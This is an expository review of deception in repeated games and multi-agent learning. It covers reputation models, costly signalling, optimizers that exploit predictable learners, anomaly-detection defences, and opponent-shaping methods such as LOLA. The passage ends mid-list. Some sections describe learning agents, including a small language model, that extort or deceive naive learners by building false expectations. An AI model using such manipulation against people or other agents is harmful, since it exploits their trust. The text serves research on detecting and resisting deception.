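- If opportunistic governments always confiscated, a single period of restraint would convince households that the government was trustworthy. Just after a betrayal there is little to confiscate, so an opportunist could gain an excellent reputation at almost no cost.
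- If opportunistic governments never confiscated, households would trust them fully even right after a betrayal. Confiscating would then have no lasting cost, and every opportunist would do it.

The opportunist therefore randomises, and the share of households that produce rises with each period of restraint. The table is based on Phelan's equations and the earlier payoffs of 1 for restraint and 4 for betrayal, each multiplied by the share of households that trust the government. Households are willing to produce if the chance of confiscation is at most one half. Each type of government has a 5% chance per period of turning into the other, and the discount factor of 0.9 already includes the chance that an opportunistic government is replaced.

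| Periods since the last betrayal | Chance that the government is trustworthy | Households that trust it | Chance that an opportunist betrays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 32% | 53% |
| 1 | 14% | 59% | 58% |
| 2 | 30% | 81% | 72% |
| 3 | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 or more | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Once every household trusts the government, an opportunist has nothing more to gain by waiting, so it always confiscates. But an opportunist that has just betrayed its households, and doesn't change type, has only about a 6% chance of reaching full trust before it betrays them again. These households face betrayals at irregular intervals, unlike the naive receivers in the previous example, who faced a lie every fourth round. A long period of restraint is still a good sign, because most governments that manage one are trustworthy.

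If governments never changed type, this cycle would disappear. A betrayal would permanently ruin the government's reputation, so an opportunist would never confiscate, since with these payoffs it would get 4 now from confiscating and 10 from lasting restraint. Phelan proves that any chance of a change in type, however small, is enough to bring betrayal back. As opportunists become less likely to turn trustworthy, rebuilding full trust takes longer, but some households always produce right after a betrayal. With the payoffs above, their share falls towards one sixth but not below it. If households knew that the government was opportunistic and would remain so, none would produce.

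Lasting restraint is possible in Phelan's model if households also consider how long ago the government last betrayed them. They can refuse to produce for a fixed number of periods after a betrayal and then trust the government fully. If they refuse for long enough and the government is patient, even an opportunist behaves well once trust has returned.

Phelan notes that trust sometimes falls before any betrayal, which his model does not account for. He conjectures that this would happen if households could see how badly the government needed money. The wary receivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment likewise grew more doubtful just before the most valuable lie.

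### Signals that cost something

Senders may also be honest when nobody can retaliate, if signalling reduces their own chance of survival enough. Biologists study this with the Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith introduced in 1991. The sender is either healthy or needy, and it can signal for help or stay silent. A healthy sender that signals is bluffing. The receiver can't see the sender's condition and decides whether to donate a resource. The players are related, so each one's payoff is its own chance of survival plus a fraction r of the other's.

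Catteeuw and Manderick had Q-learners play this game in *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*. In their main example, donating lowers the receiver's chance of survival from 1 to 0.8. A sender that doesn't signal is certain to survive if it gets the resource. Without the resource, it survives with probability 0.8 if healthy and dies if needy. Signalling, whether honest or not, multiplies the sender's chance of survival by 1 − c.

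With r = 0.25, a successful bluff raises a healthy sender's chance of survival from 0.8 to 1 − c. It also lowers the receiver's by 0.2, which counts as a loss of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for the sender. Bluffing therefore stops paying off once c exceeds 0.15. But signalling also reduces a needy sender's chance of survival, which makes helping that sender less worthwhile. If c exceeds 0.2, the receiver should never donate. Honest signalling is therefore an equilibrium only when c is between 0.15 and 0.2. Maynard Smith showed that cost-free signals can be reliably honest only if the players' interests don't conflict, which fits the theory of cheap talk.

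In the simulations, populations of 100 learners met at random and played about 10,000 times in each role. The learners kept no record of whom they had met or what had happened, so they could not punish a bluff. At r = 0.25 and a cost of 0.1, which was too low for full honesty, needy senders almost always signalled and healthy ones bluffed about half the time. Receivers donated in response to about 90% of signals and never donated to silent senders.

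Catteeuw and Manderick interpret this as an equilibrium in which senders have learned how much bluffing receivers will tolerate, but the payoffs suggest that this is only roughly true. In an exact mixed equilibrium, healthy senders would bluff about 16% of the time and receivers would donate after about 62% of signals. The difference is probably due to how receivers learn. After a signal, donating always earns the receiver 1.025, while refusing earns 1.18 if the sender was bluffing and 1 if it was needy. A receiver that refuses a few needy senders in a row concludes that refusing is worse, returns to donating, and then seldom tries refusing again. It therefore donates more often than the amount of bluffing justifies.

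These learners explore in only 1% of games, so at any moment a healthy sender either nearly always bluffs or hardly ever does. The 50% bluffing rate therefore means that either senders differ from one another or their learned policies switch between honesty and bluffing. Catteeuw and Manderick report averages over 100 simulations, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

Learners often failed to become honest even where honest signalling was an equilibrium. In many of those cases, senders learned never to signal and receivers learned always to donate. Both are better off this way because signalling lowers their payoffs. Honest signalling emerged consistently only where no other equilibrium was at least as good for both sides.

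A sharper conflict of interest can also make senders more honest. At a cost of 0.05, bluffing was most common when relatedness (r) was around 0.3 and became less common as r fell further. Receivers less closely related to the sender gain less from helping a needy one, so they tolerate fewer bluffs. Once r drops below about 0.21, they gain nothing by donating even to a sender that is certainly needy, and all signalling stops.

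## Deceiving an opponent that predicts from past play

Senders who tell the truth until a lie would benefit them most rely on receivers who expect the future to resemble the past. Many learning programs share this weakness, and an opponent that knows their learning rule can exploit it. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) work out how much such an opponent can gain.

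The planner is called the optimizer. Its opponent is a "count-based" learner, whose next move depends on how many times the optimizer has played each action, either in the whole game or in the last m rounds, but not on the order of those moves. The main example is fictitious play in separate rounds, where the learner picks whichever action would have earned it the most against the optimizer's moves so far. This rule is optimal against an opponent that draws every move at random with fixed probabilities, and the learner acts as though it faced one.

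Ahmadi and colleagues count play as non-deceptive if the optimizer announces a fixed mixture of actions and sticks to it. Randomising hides the next move but creates no false expectation. The learner responds optimally to the announced mixture, and the optimizer announces the mixture that earns it the most given that response. The deception bonus is the most that any sequence of moves could earn against the learner, minus what the best announced mixture would earn in the same number of rounds.

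### Alternating on purpose

In one of their games, the learner wants to match the optimizer's action and the optimizer wants to avoid a match. The learner can also opt out by playing C, which earns it an amount e so small that it adds up to less than 1 over the whole game. The table shows the payoffs, with the optimizer's first.

| | Learner plays A | Learner plays B | Learner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
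| **Optimizer plays a** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, e |
| **Optimizer plays b** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, e |

No announced mixture earns the optimizer more than 0. If the optimizer noticeably favors one action, the learner matches that action and the optimizer loses. If the optimizer plays both equally often, the learner opts out.

Now suppose the optimizer announces nothing and plays b, a, b, a and so on. The learner breaks ties in favour of A, then B.

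| Round | Learner's totals for A, B and C | Learner plays | Optimizer plays | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | A | b | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, e | B | a | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2e | C | b | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1, 3e | B | a | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 4e | C | b | 0 |

From round 2 on, the learner alternates between B and C, and the optimizer earns 1 in every even round. With the point from round 1, it has 51 points after 100 rounds. The optimizer can't do better, because after the first round it wins only by playing the action it has used less often. Each such win brings the two counts closer together, and once they are equal, it has to play a round that earns 0 to make them unequal again.

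A fair coin would produce roughly the same counts but earn 0 on average, so the entire gain comes from the order of the moves. The learner's estimate of how often the optimizer plays each action is accurate in the long run, but it is wrong about the next move because the optimizer always plays *a* after *b*.

Unlike in the inspection game, only one player learns here. The other player, the optimizer, alternates between moves as part of a fixed plan, because no other plan earns more.

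### What the bonus measures

Deception earns the optimizer nothing extra if one of the learner's actions is best whatever the optimizer does. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a counting learner always defects. The optimizer can't lure it into cooperating and does best to defect too, so the two can't sustain cooperation.

In the inspection game, a small bonus can hide a large loss. Suppose the inspector is a counting learner that finds out afterwards which trusted reports were false, and that it trusts when its totals are tied. Always trusting would have lost it 3 for each past lie, and always checking would have lost it 1 for each round. It therefore trusts as long as lies make up no more than a third of past reports. The reporter's best plan is to lie in round 1, report honestly in rounds 2 and 3 while the inspector checks, and repeat this three-round cycle. Over 100 rounds, the inspector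 trusts all 34 lies and checks all 66 honest reports.

The reporter earns 34 points from this plan. It could have earned 33.3 by announcing that a third of its reports would be false, because an inspector that breaks ties in favour of trust would still have trusted its reports. Deception therefore gains the reporter less than 1 point over the announced mixture, but it raises the inspector's loss from 100 points to 168.

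Ahmadi and colleagues also show that the bonus has no upper limit. They add a third action to the matching game, c, which gives the optimizer a large payoff at the learner's expense if the learner has opted out. The optimizer plays b and a to even out the counts, then plays c just as the learner opts out. After that loss the learner never opts out again, and the optimizer wins a point in every remaining round by alternating. In 100 rounds it earns 99 points plus the large payoff. An honest optimizer would have to announce c so rarely that opting out still benefited the learner, and would earn less than 1 point in total.

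Sometimes the optimizer has to accept a poor round to set up a good one. In another of their games, one action always earns it 0, but playing it leads the learner to a reply against which the other action earns, say, 10. Alternating the two actions averages 5 a round, while always choosing the best immediate reply averages 1. However, the optimizer could also earn almost 5 by announcing that it will choose at random, playing the first action slightly more than half the time, so almost all of the gain in this game comes from planning ahead rather than from deception.

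The optimizer's best plan need not be a short cycle. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which the learner makes a mistake that benefits the optimizer only when the totals for the learner's other actions are all exactly zero. The payoffs are prime numbers, so the totals take many rounds to reach zero together. With five actions for the optimizer and the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, the optimizer needs 12,901 rounds to profit from the mistake, and any shorter repeating pattern earns it nothing.

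### Finding the best plan

A computer can find the best plan quickly if the optimizer has few actions. Two actions and 100 rounds allow about 10³⁰ different sequences, but only 5,150 different pairs of action counts. Since the learner ignores order, the program only has to store the highest total payoff among the sequences that produce each pair. It fills in the table from the shortest sequences to the longest, choosing the best last action for each pair. With k actions and T rounds, the table has on the order of Tᵏ entries, so this dynamic program becomes impractical as k grows.

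If the learner remembers only the last m rounds, the program tracks those moves instead. In a long game, an optimizer with k actions can then come close to the maximum payoff by repeating a single cycle of at most kᵐ moves. With two actions and a three-round memory, the cycle has at most eight moves. A sender who lies every fourth round to receivers who remember only the last three rounds follows such a cycle.

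This search is too slow when the learner has a long memory. Ahmadi and colleagues offer a plan that is faster to compute and earns at least half of the maximum when payoffs can't be negative. It divides the game into blocks as long as the learner's memory. The optimizer uses one block to fill the memory with whatever will help it most in the next, when it collects the payoff. The guarantee holds because the best possible plan must earn at least half of its total in either the odd or the even blocks.

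The optimizer doesn't need to know the learner's exact rule if it has a list of candidates. It prepares the best two-block plan against each candidate, tries these plans, and gradually favours those that give it high payoffs. This again secures about half of the maximum in a long game. The proof assumes that the optimizer can use a blank action, worth 0 to both players, to clear the learner's memory.

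Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, against a counting learner with full memory, it is NP-hard to find a plan that earns any fixed fraction of the maximum, even in zero-sum games. Their proof encodes a logical formula in the payoffs. The optimizer has two actions for each variable, one that sets it to true and one that sets it to false. The learner exposes itself to a huge loss only after the optimizer has set every variable exactly once and satisfied every clause. A fast method for finding good plans would therefore also solve such formulas, which computer scientists believe no fast method can do. The result concerns the worst case in games with many actions, so a learner in a small game can't rely on it for protection.

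To estimate how much an agent typically gains from deception, Ahmadi and colleagues generated games with random payoffs between −1 and 1, using 500 games for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where the players' interests could overlap. In both kinds of game, the bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Adding actions increased the bonus in zero-sum games but made little difference in the others. They suggest that extra actions give the optimizer better responses to a predictable opponent, but that when interests can overlap, extra actions also create more outcomes that suit both players. Real conflicts have more structure than random payoffs, so the comparison between the two kinds of game is more informative than the size of the bonus in either.

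### Which learners an opponent can exploit

The large bonus in zero-sum games depends on how predictable the counting learner is. A learner's regret is how much more its best single action would have earned. The counting learner's regret is large in the matching game, where it loses 51 points in 100 rounds although opting out every time would have earned it a small profit. A no-regret learner's regret becomes negligible per round, as it did for the regularized learners in the inspection game. Such a learner would lose at most its total regret, which for standard rules grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the optimizer's gain per round would approach zero.

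This protection doesn't extend to all games. Ahmadi and colleagues report that Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied games that aren't zero-sum and in which the learner has more than two actions. They showed that an optimizer can earn more against many no-regret learners in these games than it would by announcing its best mixture. The vulnerable learners, such as multiplicative weights, are "mean-based", meaning they rarely use an action whose total past payoff is far behind another's. The optimizer can give one of the learner's actions a large lead, then change its own behaviour and profit while the learner still favours that action.

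A learner can defend itself by keeping a separate record of results for each of its own actions. In the matching game, the counting learner loses 1 every time it plays B after the opening round, because the optimizer always plays a in those rounds. This pattern isn't visible in the learner's overall totals, but a separate record for B would show that A would have won every time. If the learner could not have done better by replacing any action with another in all the rounds where it used that action, then each action was a best response to the optimizer's play in those rounds. Ties aside, the optimizer then earned no more in those rounds than it would have by announcing the same mixture, so it gets no bonus. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) characterised the learning rules that hold an optimizer to this limit.

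An opponent can also deceive a learner by interfering with its experiments. In *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024), two firms find their prices by varying them slightly, each at its own frequency, and moving them in whichever direction coincides with higher profit. A firm that discovers its rival's frequency can vary its own price at that frequency too. When the victim raises its price slightly, it gains sales because the deceiver's price rises at the same moment, and it concludes that customers mind high prices less than they do. In one example, the victim's price rises from 43.3 to 58.3 and its profit falls from 889 to 828, while the deceiver's profit rises from 222 to 1,000. Prices settle at this new point instead of cycling, provided that the variations are small and fast, the deceiver adjusts its interference slowly, and the firms start close enough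 to it. The interference must also stay below a limit, which in this example is 1.5 times the victim's own variation. The deceiver uses about 0.8 times. Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems*, extend the model to any number of firms and prove that prices remain stable as long as the combined strength of all interference is below 1. Unlike agents that shape an opponent by gradient, the deceiver doesn't calculate how its own moves will change the victim's next learning step.

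### Noticing an opponent that one cannot understand

A victim may notice that something is wrong even when it cannot work out what a cleverer opponent is doing. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) build a defence on this idea in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. They rank agents by depth of mentalising, the number of layers in an agent's model of its opponent. An agent at level −1 has no such model and only reacts. An agent at level 0 assumes its opponent is at level −1, an agent at level 1 assumes level 0, and so on. An agent therefore cannot correctly explain the behaviour of anyone at its own level or above. It fits that behaviour to the nearest type it knows, and a deeper opponent can choose which type that will be.

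The test is an iterated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the unit as proposed. If it refuses, both get nothing. The receiver is at level 0 and knows of two kinds of sender. One makes offers at random. The other has a threshold, either 0.1 or 0.5, and its payoff from a deal is the share it keeps minus that threshold. Refusing leads a threshold sender to offer more, but it doesn't change a random sender's offers, so the receiver does best to accept everything a random sender offers.

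A level-1 sender can exploit this by posing as a random one. It opens with a generous offer that a threshold sender would rarely make, and the receiver infers that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to produce this run of offers as any other, so the receiver still treats the sender as random and keeps accepting. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's threshold.

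The defence adds two tests, which the receiver applies to each type of sender it knows:

- **Typical behaviour.** The receiver simulates many sequences of offers from that type and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. It compresses the actual offers as well. A long run of identical low offers compresses much further than random offers do, which gives the impostor away.
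- **Expected reward.** The receiver simulates how much it should have earned by now from that type. Its actual total must lie within a chosen band around the middle of the simulated totals.

If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it concludes that it faces an opponent outside its model and switches to a defensive policy.

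Similar tests would expose the alternating optimizer in the matching game. A fair coin has only a 1 in 512 chance of alternating perfectly for ten rounds, and by then the optimizer has earned 6 points. If the learner then opted out permanently, the optimizer would earn nothing more. But the learner would need to remember the order of the moves, which a count-based learner ignores by definition.

### A threat that the deceiver can foresee

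In the ultimatum game, the defensive policy is a version of grim trigger. After a failed test, the receiver refuses every later offer, although refusing costs it money too. This threat deters a deeper opponent because that opponent can simulate the receiver's tests and the refusals that follow a failure. The threat is credible because the receiver doesn't reconsider its policy when the time comes to refuse.

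A sender with a threshold of 0.1 that imitates random offers averaging 0.5 gains an average of 0.4 a round. If it cuts one offer to 0.1 and sets off the alarm, it gains an extra 0.4 once but loses 0.4 in every remaining round, so the cut leaves it worse off if at least two rounds remain. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 gains nothing from offers that average 0.5, so it has no such gains to lose by setting off the alarm. It must either deceive profitably or stay out. In the simulations, this sender took part only when the tests were lenient.

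Alon and colleagues found that the defence made deception less profitable but didn't stop it. Both kinds of sender still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and make some generous ones. With one combination of settings, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The low-threshold sender kept posing as random until this required offers that no longer benefited it, and then let the alarm end the game.

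A fairer split doesn't necessarily leave the receiver better off. Some settings hardly reduced the receiver's earnings compared with the game without the defence, but others cut them by more than half. The receiver earned from almost nothing to almost 0.5 a round, depending on the settings and the sender's threshold.

### From deception back to honesty

Alon and colleagues also tested the defence in a zero-sum game, where it made a deceiver return to honest play. The game uses one of two payoff tables, chosen at random, for all 12 rounds. The row player may know which table applies, but the column player never does. The players see each other's moves but learn their payoffs only at the end. Each table entry is the amount the column player pays the row player.

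| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table 1, top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Table 1, bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Table 2, top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Table 2, bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player at level −1 assumes that the column player chooses at random. When table 1 applies, it plays top, which would earn 2 points on average, compared with 0.67 for bottom. A level-0 column player infers from this move that table 1 applies, so it plays middle and loses nothing. A level-1 row player can predict that inference, so it opens with bottom, as if table 2 applied. The column player then chooses left and loses 4 points to the row player. Without the defence, the row player finished 7 points ahead on average, close to the 8-point gap that one round of full deception produces.

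A level-2 column player recognises this trick. It chooses right while the row player is still playing bottom, and wins 2 each time. The level-1 row player cannot model an opponent that detects the trick, so it attributes these moves to chance and keeps losing.

If the row player has the defence, it notices that its opponent chooses right more often than any column player it can model. It relies on the moves alone because it doesn't see its rewards until the end. It then switches to the row with the better worst case. In table 1 that is top, which never earns less than 0, whereas bottom can lose 2. Top is also what an honest row player would choose. The column player responds with middle, and both get 0.

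The deceiver has become honest because someone exploited its deception. It can't reconsider a type of opponent it has ruled out, so it won't start deceiving again and switches only once in the game. A row player that could forget the alarm might return to deception, as governments can in the reputation models.

### The cost of false alarms

The two tests can also wrongly rule out an opponent that isn't deceiving anyone. Suppose the receiver in the ultimatum game accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of those it simulated. By construction, a genuinely random sender falls outside that band about 60% of the time at any one check, and a single failure rules it out for good. The receiver then refuses offers worth 0.5 on average, and refusing can't improve them because a random sender doesn't respond to refusals. In the simulations, strict settings practically ended the game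 with random senders.

Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings and found that none was best against every sender. The settings that worked best against the low-threshold sender were not the best against the high-threshold or random sender. The receiver can't tune its tests on deceivers in advance, since it has no model of what they do. A deceiver that knows the settings can calculate exactly how much it can deceive the receiver without failing the tests.

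The defence also assumes that any mismatch comes from a more sophisticated opponent. The same alarm would go off if the receiver's expectations about ordinary senders were slightly wrong, or if a sender were unusually generous, because the reward test also fails when earnings are too high. Alon and colleagues compare such overreactions to paranoia. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, so the receiver could respond less severely to weak evidence. If the players could communicate, the receiver could also warn the sender before retaliating.

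## Agents that anticipate how the other will learn

Ahmadi and colleagues' optimizer exploited a learner by planning its moves around a known learning rule. An agent that is itself learning can do something similar in small steps. Before each update, it predicts how the other agent will respond to a new policy and uses that prediction to choose its own. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when both agents gain from it. Ordinary learners ignore the possibility that their own behaviour is teaching the other agent to defect.

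### The term that LOLA adds

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters that determine two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected discounted payoffs. The ordinary policy gradient changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ fastest while agent 2's policy stays fixed:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∂V₁/∂θ₁

Here α is the step size. Researchers call an agent that learns this way a naive learner. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method called LOLA, which instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), the payoff that agent 1 can expect after agent 2 has taken one naive step, Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂. For small steps, the rule becomes

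θ₁ ← θ₁ + α [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

The extra term is the product of two factors. The first, ∂V₁/∂θ₂, is how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes. The second is how much a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. With many parameters, the first is a vector and the second is a matrix. A LOLA agent therefore favours changes to its own policy that steer the other agent's learning to its own advantage.

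Generous tit for tat shows why it matters to anticipate the other agent's learning. Suppose agent 1 forgives a defection with probability g, agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round, and both care about their average payoff in the standard game. If agent 2 always cooperates, agent 1 earns 3 a round whatever g is, so the ordinary gradient for g is zero and g can drift. At q = 1, agent 2's payoff changes with q at the rate 1 − 3g. This rate is negative once g exceeds 1/3, so agent 2 learns to defect.

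LOLA's extra term is not zero. Agent 1's payoff rises with q at the rate 1 + 2g, and agent 2's incentive to cooperate falls with g at the rate 3. The product, −3(1 + 2g), is negative for every g, so a LOLA agent becomes less forgiving even though nobody has defected. This preserves the untested threat to retaliate, which ordinary learners tend to lose.

However, the term supports cooperation only when a LOLA agent can make its own cooperation depend on what the other player did. In a single round, the other player's gain from defecting rises from 1 to 2 if the agent cooperates, so the term pushes the agent towards defection.

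### LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and his co-authors tested the rule in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other got −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The discount factor was 0.96.

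After 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and their policies matched tit for tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA's average fell to −1.17. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers were surprised that the agents rediscovered tit for tat.

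A separate comparison matched different kinds of learners against each other, including a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent is using LOLA. The table shows the average payoff of the agent in each row.

| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| **Second-order LOLA** | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

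LOLA did better than naive learning against every opponent, and an agent that tried to outguess LOLA did worse than one that simply used it. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that agents would not enter an arms race to anticipate each other more and more deeply, at least among gradient-based learning rules. They left open whether a more thorough search could exploit LOLA.

LOLA also made play steadier in matching pennies, a coin game whose only equilibrium is mixed. Naive learners ended up making nearly the same choice every time, which the other player could exploit, and their payoffs swung widely. LOLA agents settled close to a 50–50 mix, possibly because they anticipated that if they exploited the other's deviation from that mix, the other's next learning step would leave them open to exploitation.

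### From LOLA to the methods of 2026

LOLA requires the other agent's payoffs and its policy, or at least a good estimate of the policy. In a grid game where players could take each other's coins, about 80% of the coins collected by LOLA agents with full access were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate the other's policy from its moves.

LOLA also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without adapting to the other's shaping. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA is meant to remove this inconsistency, while another successor, stable opponent shaping, blends LOLA with a rule that has stronger convergence guarantees.

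Lu and colleagues introduced model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) in 2022. It treats a whole series of games, during which the opponent keeps learning, as one long game. The agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it the most reward over the series, without predicting the opponent's individual learning steps.

Advantage Alignment, by Duque and colleagues, replaces LOLA's second derivatives with a simpler calculation. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average choice in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two players is

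modified advantage = A₁ + βδ × (discounted sum of agent 1's past advantages) × A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the current action's advantages for the two agents, δ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. The formula directly rewards reciprocity. Suppose βδ is 1 and an action loses one point for agent 1 but gains two for agent 2. If agent 1's past advantages add up to +1, the modified advantage is −1 + 1 × 2 = 1, and agent 1 learns to help. If they add up to −1, the modified advantage is −1 − 1 × 2 = −3, and agent 1 learns to withhold help.

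This rule is simple enough to use for training language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in social dilemmas. Models trained with an adapted form of Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, and they were robust against agents trained specifically to exploit them.

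In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without building in a model of how the other learns. Each agent was a neural network that remembered all 100 rounds of a game. Agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, without being told which. They learned to identify the kind of opponent during the game and adjust to it, and pairs of learning agents came to cooperate. When the researchers told agents which kind of opponent they faced, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up in mutual defection.

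An agent's learning rule can itself be learned. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to determine how an agent should change its policy after each match. The method, DUOS, uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. It ranked first on average in tournaments across five games, but third in the coin-collecting game, where the learned rule amounted to an ordinary policy gradient.

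In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS's behavior depended on its opponent. When DUOS played a copy of itself, both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. When it played a naive learner, the learner ended up cooperating 92.9% of the time and DUOS only 16.4%. To check that this came from DUOS shaping the learner, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS's policy kept changing, not just on the final policy.

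### Extorting a naive learner

These results also support the main objection to opponent shaping, which is that an agent able to teach cooperation is equally able to manipulate. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. Two naive copies ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 each per round. When one copy was a shaper, it earned 3.96 per round and the other earned 0.10.

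The learner would have earned at least 1 by always defecting. A fixed strategy can't push an opponent that responds optimally below 1, but a shaper can exploit a learner that responds only to recent results. The shaper's cooperation fell sharply at first, levelled off while the learner continued to cooperate, and then slowly declined again. Learners that were more cooperative at the start lost slightly more, because the shaper spent less time encouraging them to cooperate.

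The defection is open because the learner sees every move, but early cooperation can deceive the learner if it trains it to expect returns that the shaper later withholds, much as senders tell the truth until a lie benefits them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) saw this pattern within a single series of games. Their shapers defected little at first, which made naive learners more cooperative, and then exploited them towards the end. The shaper's learned policy already included this switch, while the learner's policy changed in response to the shaper's play.

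Other methods target the opponent's beliefs directly. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents one that calculates how an agent's actions will change those beliefs. The method has no built-in aim to deceive, but its reward can favour concealment or confusion as readily as cooperation. It improved results in controlled games, but in richer games with hidden roles its performance depended heavily on how well the agent estimated payoffs.

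One reply to the objection is that shaping can benefit the learner too. In Foerster and colleagues' comparison, a naive learner earned −1.54 against LOLA but −1.99 against another naive learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues found a larger benefit in the stag hunt, where two players do best by hunting a stag together but each can hunt a hare instead. Naive pairs chose the hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper led both players to the stag and about 3.96 each. Whether this reply holds depends on the game. In the stag hunt, the shaper's best outcome is also the learner's, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the shaper gains most when the learner cooperates alone. The prisoner's dilemma shaper led its opponent to lasting cooperation only when the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff.

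The experiments also used one small model, which chose its moves as single words and could not negotiate. They show that language-model agents can be vulnerable to shaping, but not how vulnerable larger models are.

### When both agents can shape

Another reply is that extortion stops working when the victim can also shape its opponent's learning. Meulemans and his co-authors first trained shapers against naive learners until the shapers learned to extort them, then let two of these shapers learn against each other. Both became cooperative. An extortionate policy rewards the opponent for cooperating more, so two agents using such policies push each other towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues reproduced each step of this sequence. An agent that adapted during a game was open to extortion, a second agent learned to extort it, and two such extorters moved towards cooperation when they trained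 together.

Shaping an opponent's learning works only if agents continue to meet opponents whose behaviour they can influence. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, groups that mixed shapers and naive learners reached cooperation, but groups of shapers alone could not escape mutual defection. Without naive learners, a shaper never observes that its conduct changes how others behave later. However, naive learners in Foerster and colleagues' comparison would have earned more by switching to LOLA, and if they all switched, the group might lose the mix that cooperation requires. Weis and colleagues' agents partly avoid this problem because each adapts quickly during a game and learns slowly across games, but they still needed varied fixed opponents in training.

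Two shapers can also misjudge each other. Meulemans and colleagues varied how many learning steps LOLA agents looked ahead. With few steps, each agent's model of its opponent stayed close to the real one, and the pair cooperated. With many steps, each agent modeled the other as a naive learner that it could easily influence. Two agents that looked 20 steps ahead earned little against each other, although the same policies could extort a naive learner. Their payoffs were low because they tried and failed to extort each other, not because they defected unconditionally.

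Misjudging an opponent can do more harm in chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve and both get nothing if neither does. M-FOS and a related method called SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, and in Lee and colleagues' tournament both went straight. DUOS, which had learned its rule in the prisoner's dilemma, did not swerve either, so it mostly crashed with them. M-FOS and SHAPER also scored lowest when they played copies of themselves.

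Training an agent against opponents that look for its weaknesses can make it harder to exploit. In matching pennies, this training reduced what an exploiter could gain against DUOS from 0.376 to 0.144 a round. The protection is partial and covers only the kinds of exploiter that training can produce.

### Punishing a learning rule

An agent can also respond to how another agent learns without trying to steer each step of that learning. *Towards cooperation in learning games*, by Clifton and Riché of the Center on Long-Term Risk, introduces learning tit for tat, in which an agent cooperates as long as the other appears to follow a cooperative learning rule and punishes it otherwise. A single defection is weak evidence of an uncooperative rule, because even a cooperative learner sometimes defects while it explores.

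The agent has to define cooperation first. It uses a welfare function, a measure of how good an outcome is for everyone, which in the experiments is the sum of both payoffs. One neural network learns to maximise that sum, and another learns to minimise the other player's payoff for use as punishment. The test then works as follows:

1. The agent calculates how probable the other's recent actions would be if it were learning to maximise the sum. It estimates how much the other explores, so that it doesn't mistake experiments for selfishness.
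2. It calculates how probable the same actions are under a flexible model, fitted to whatever the other has done.
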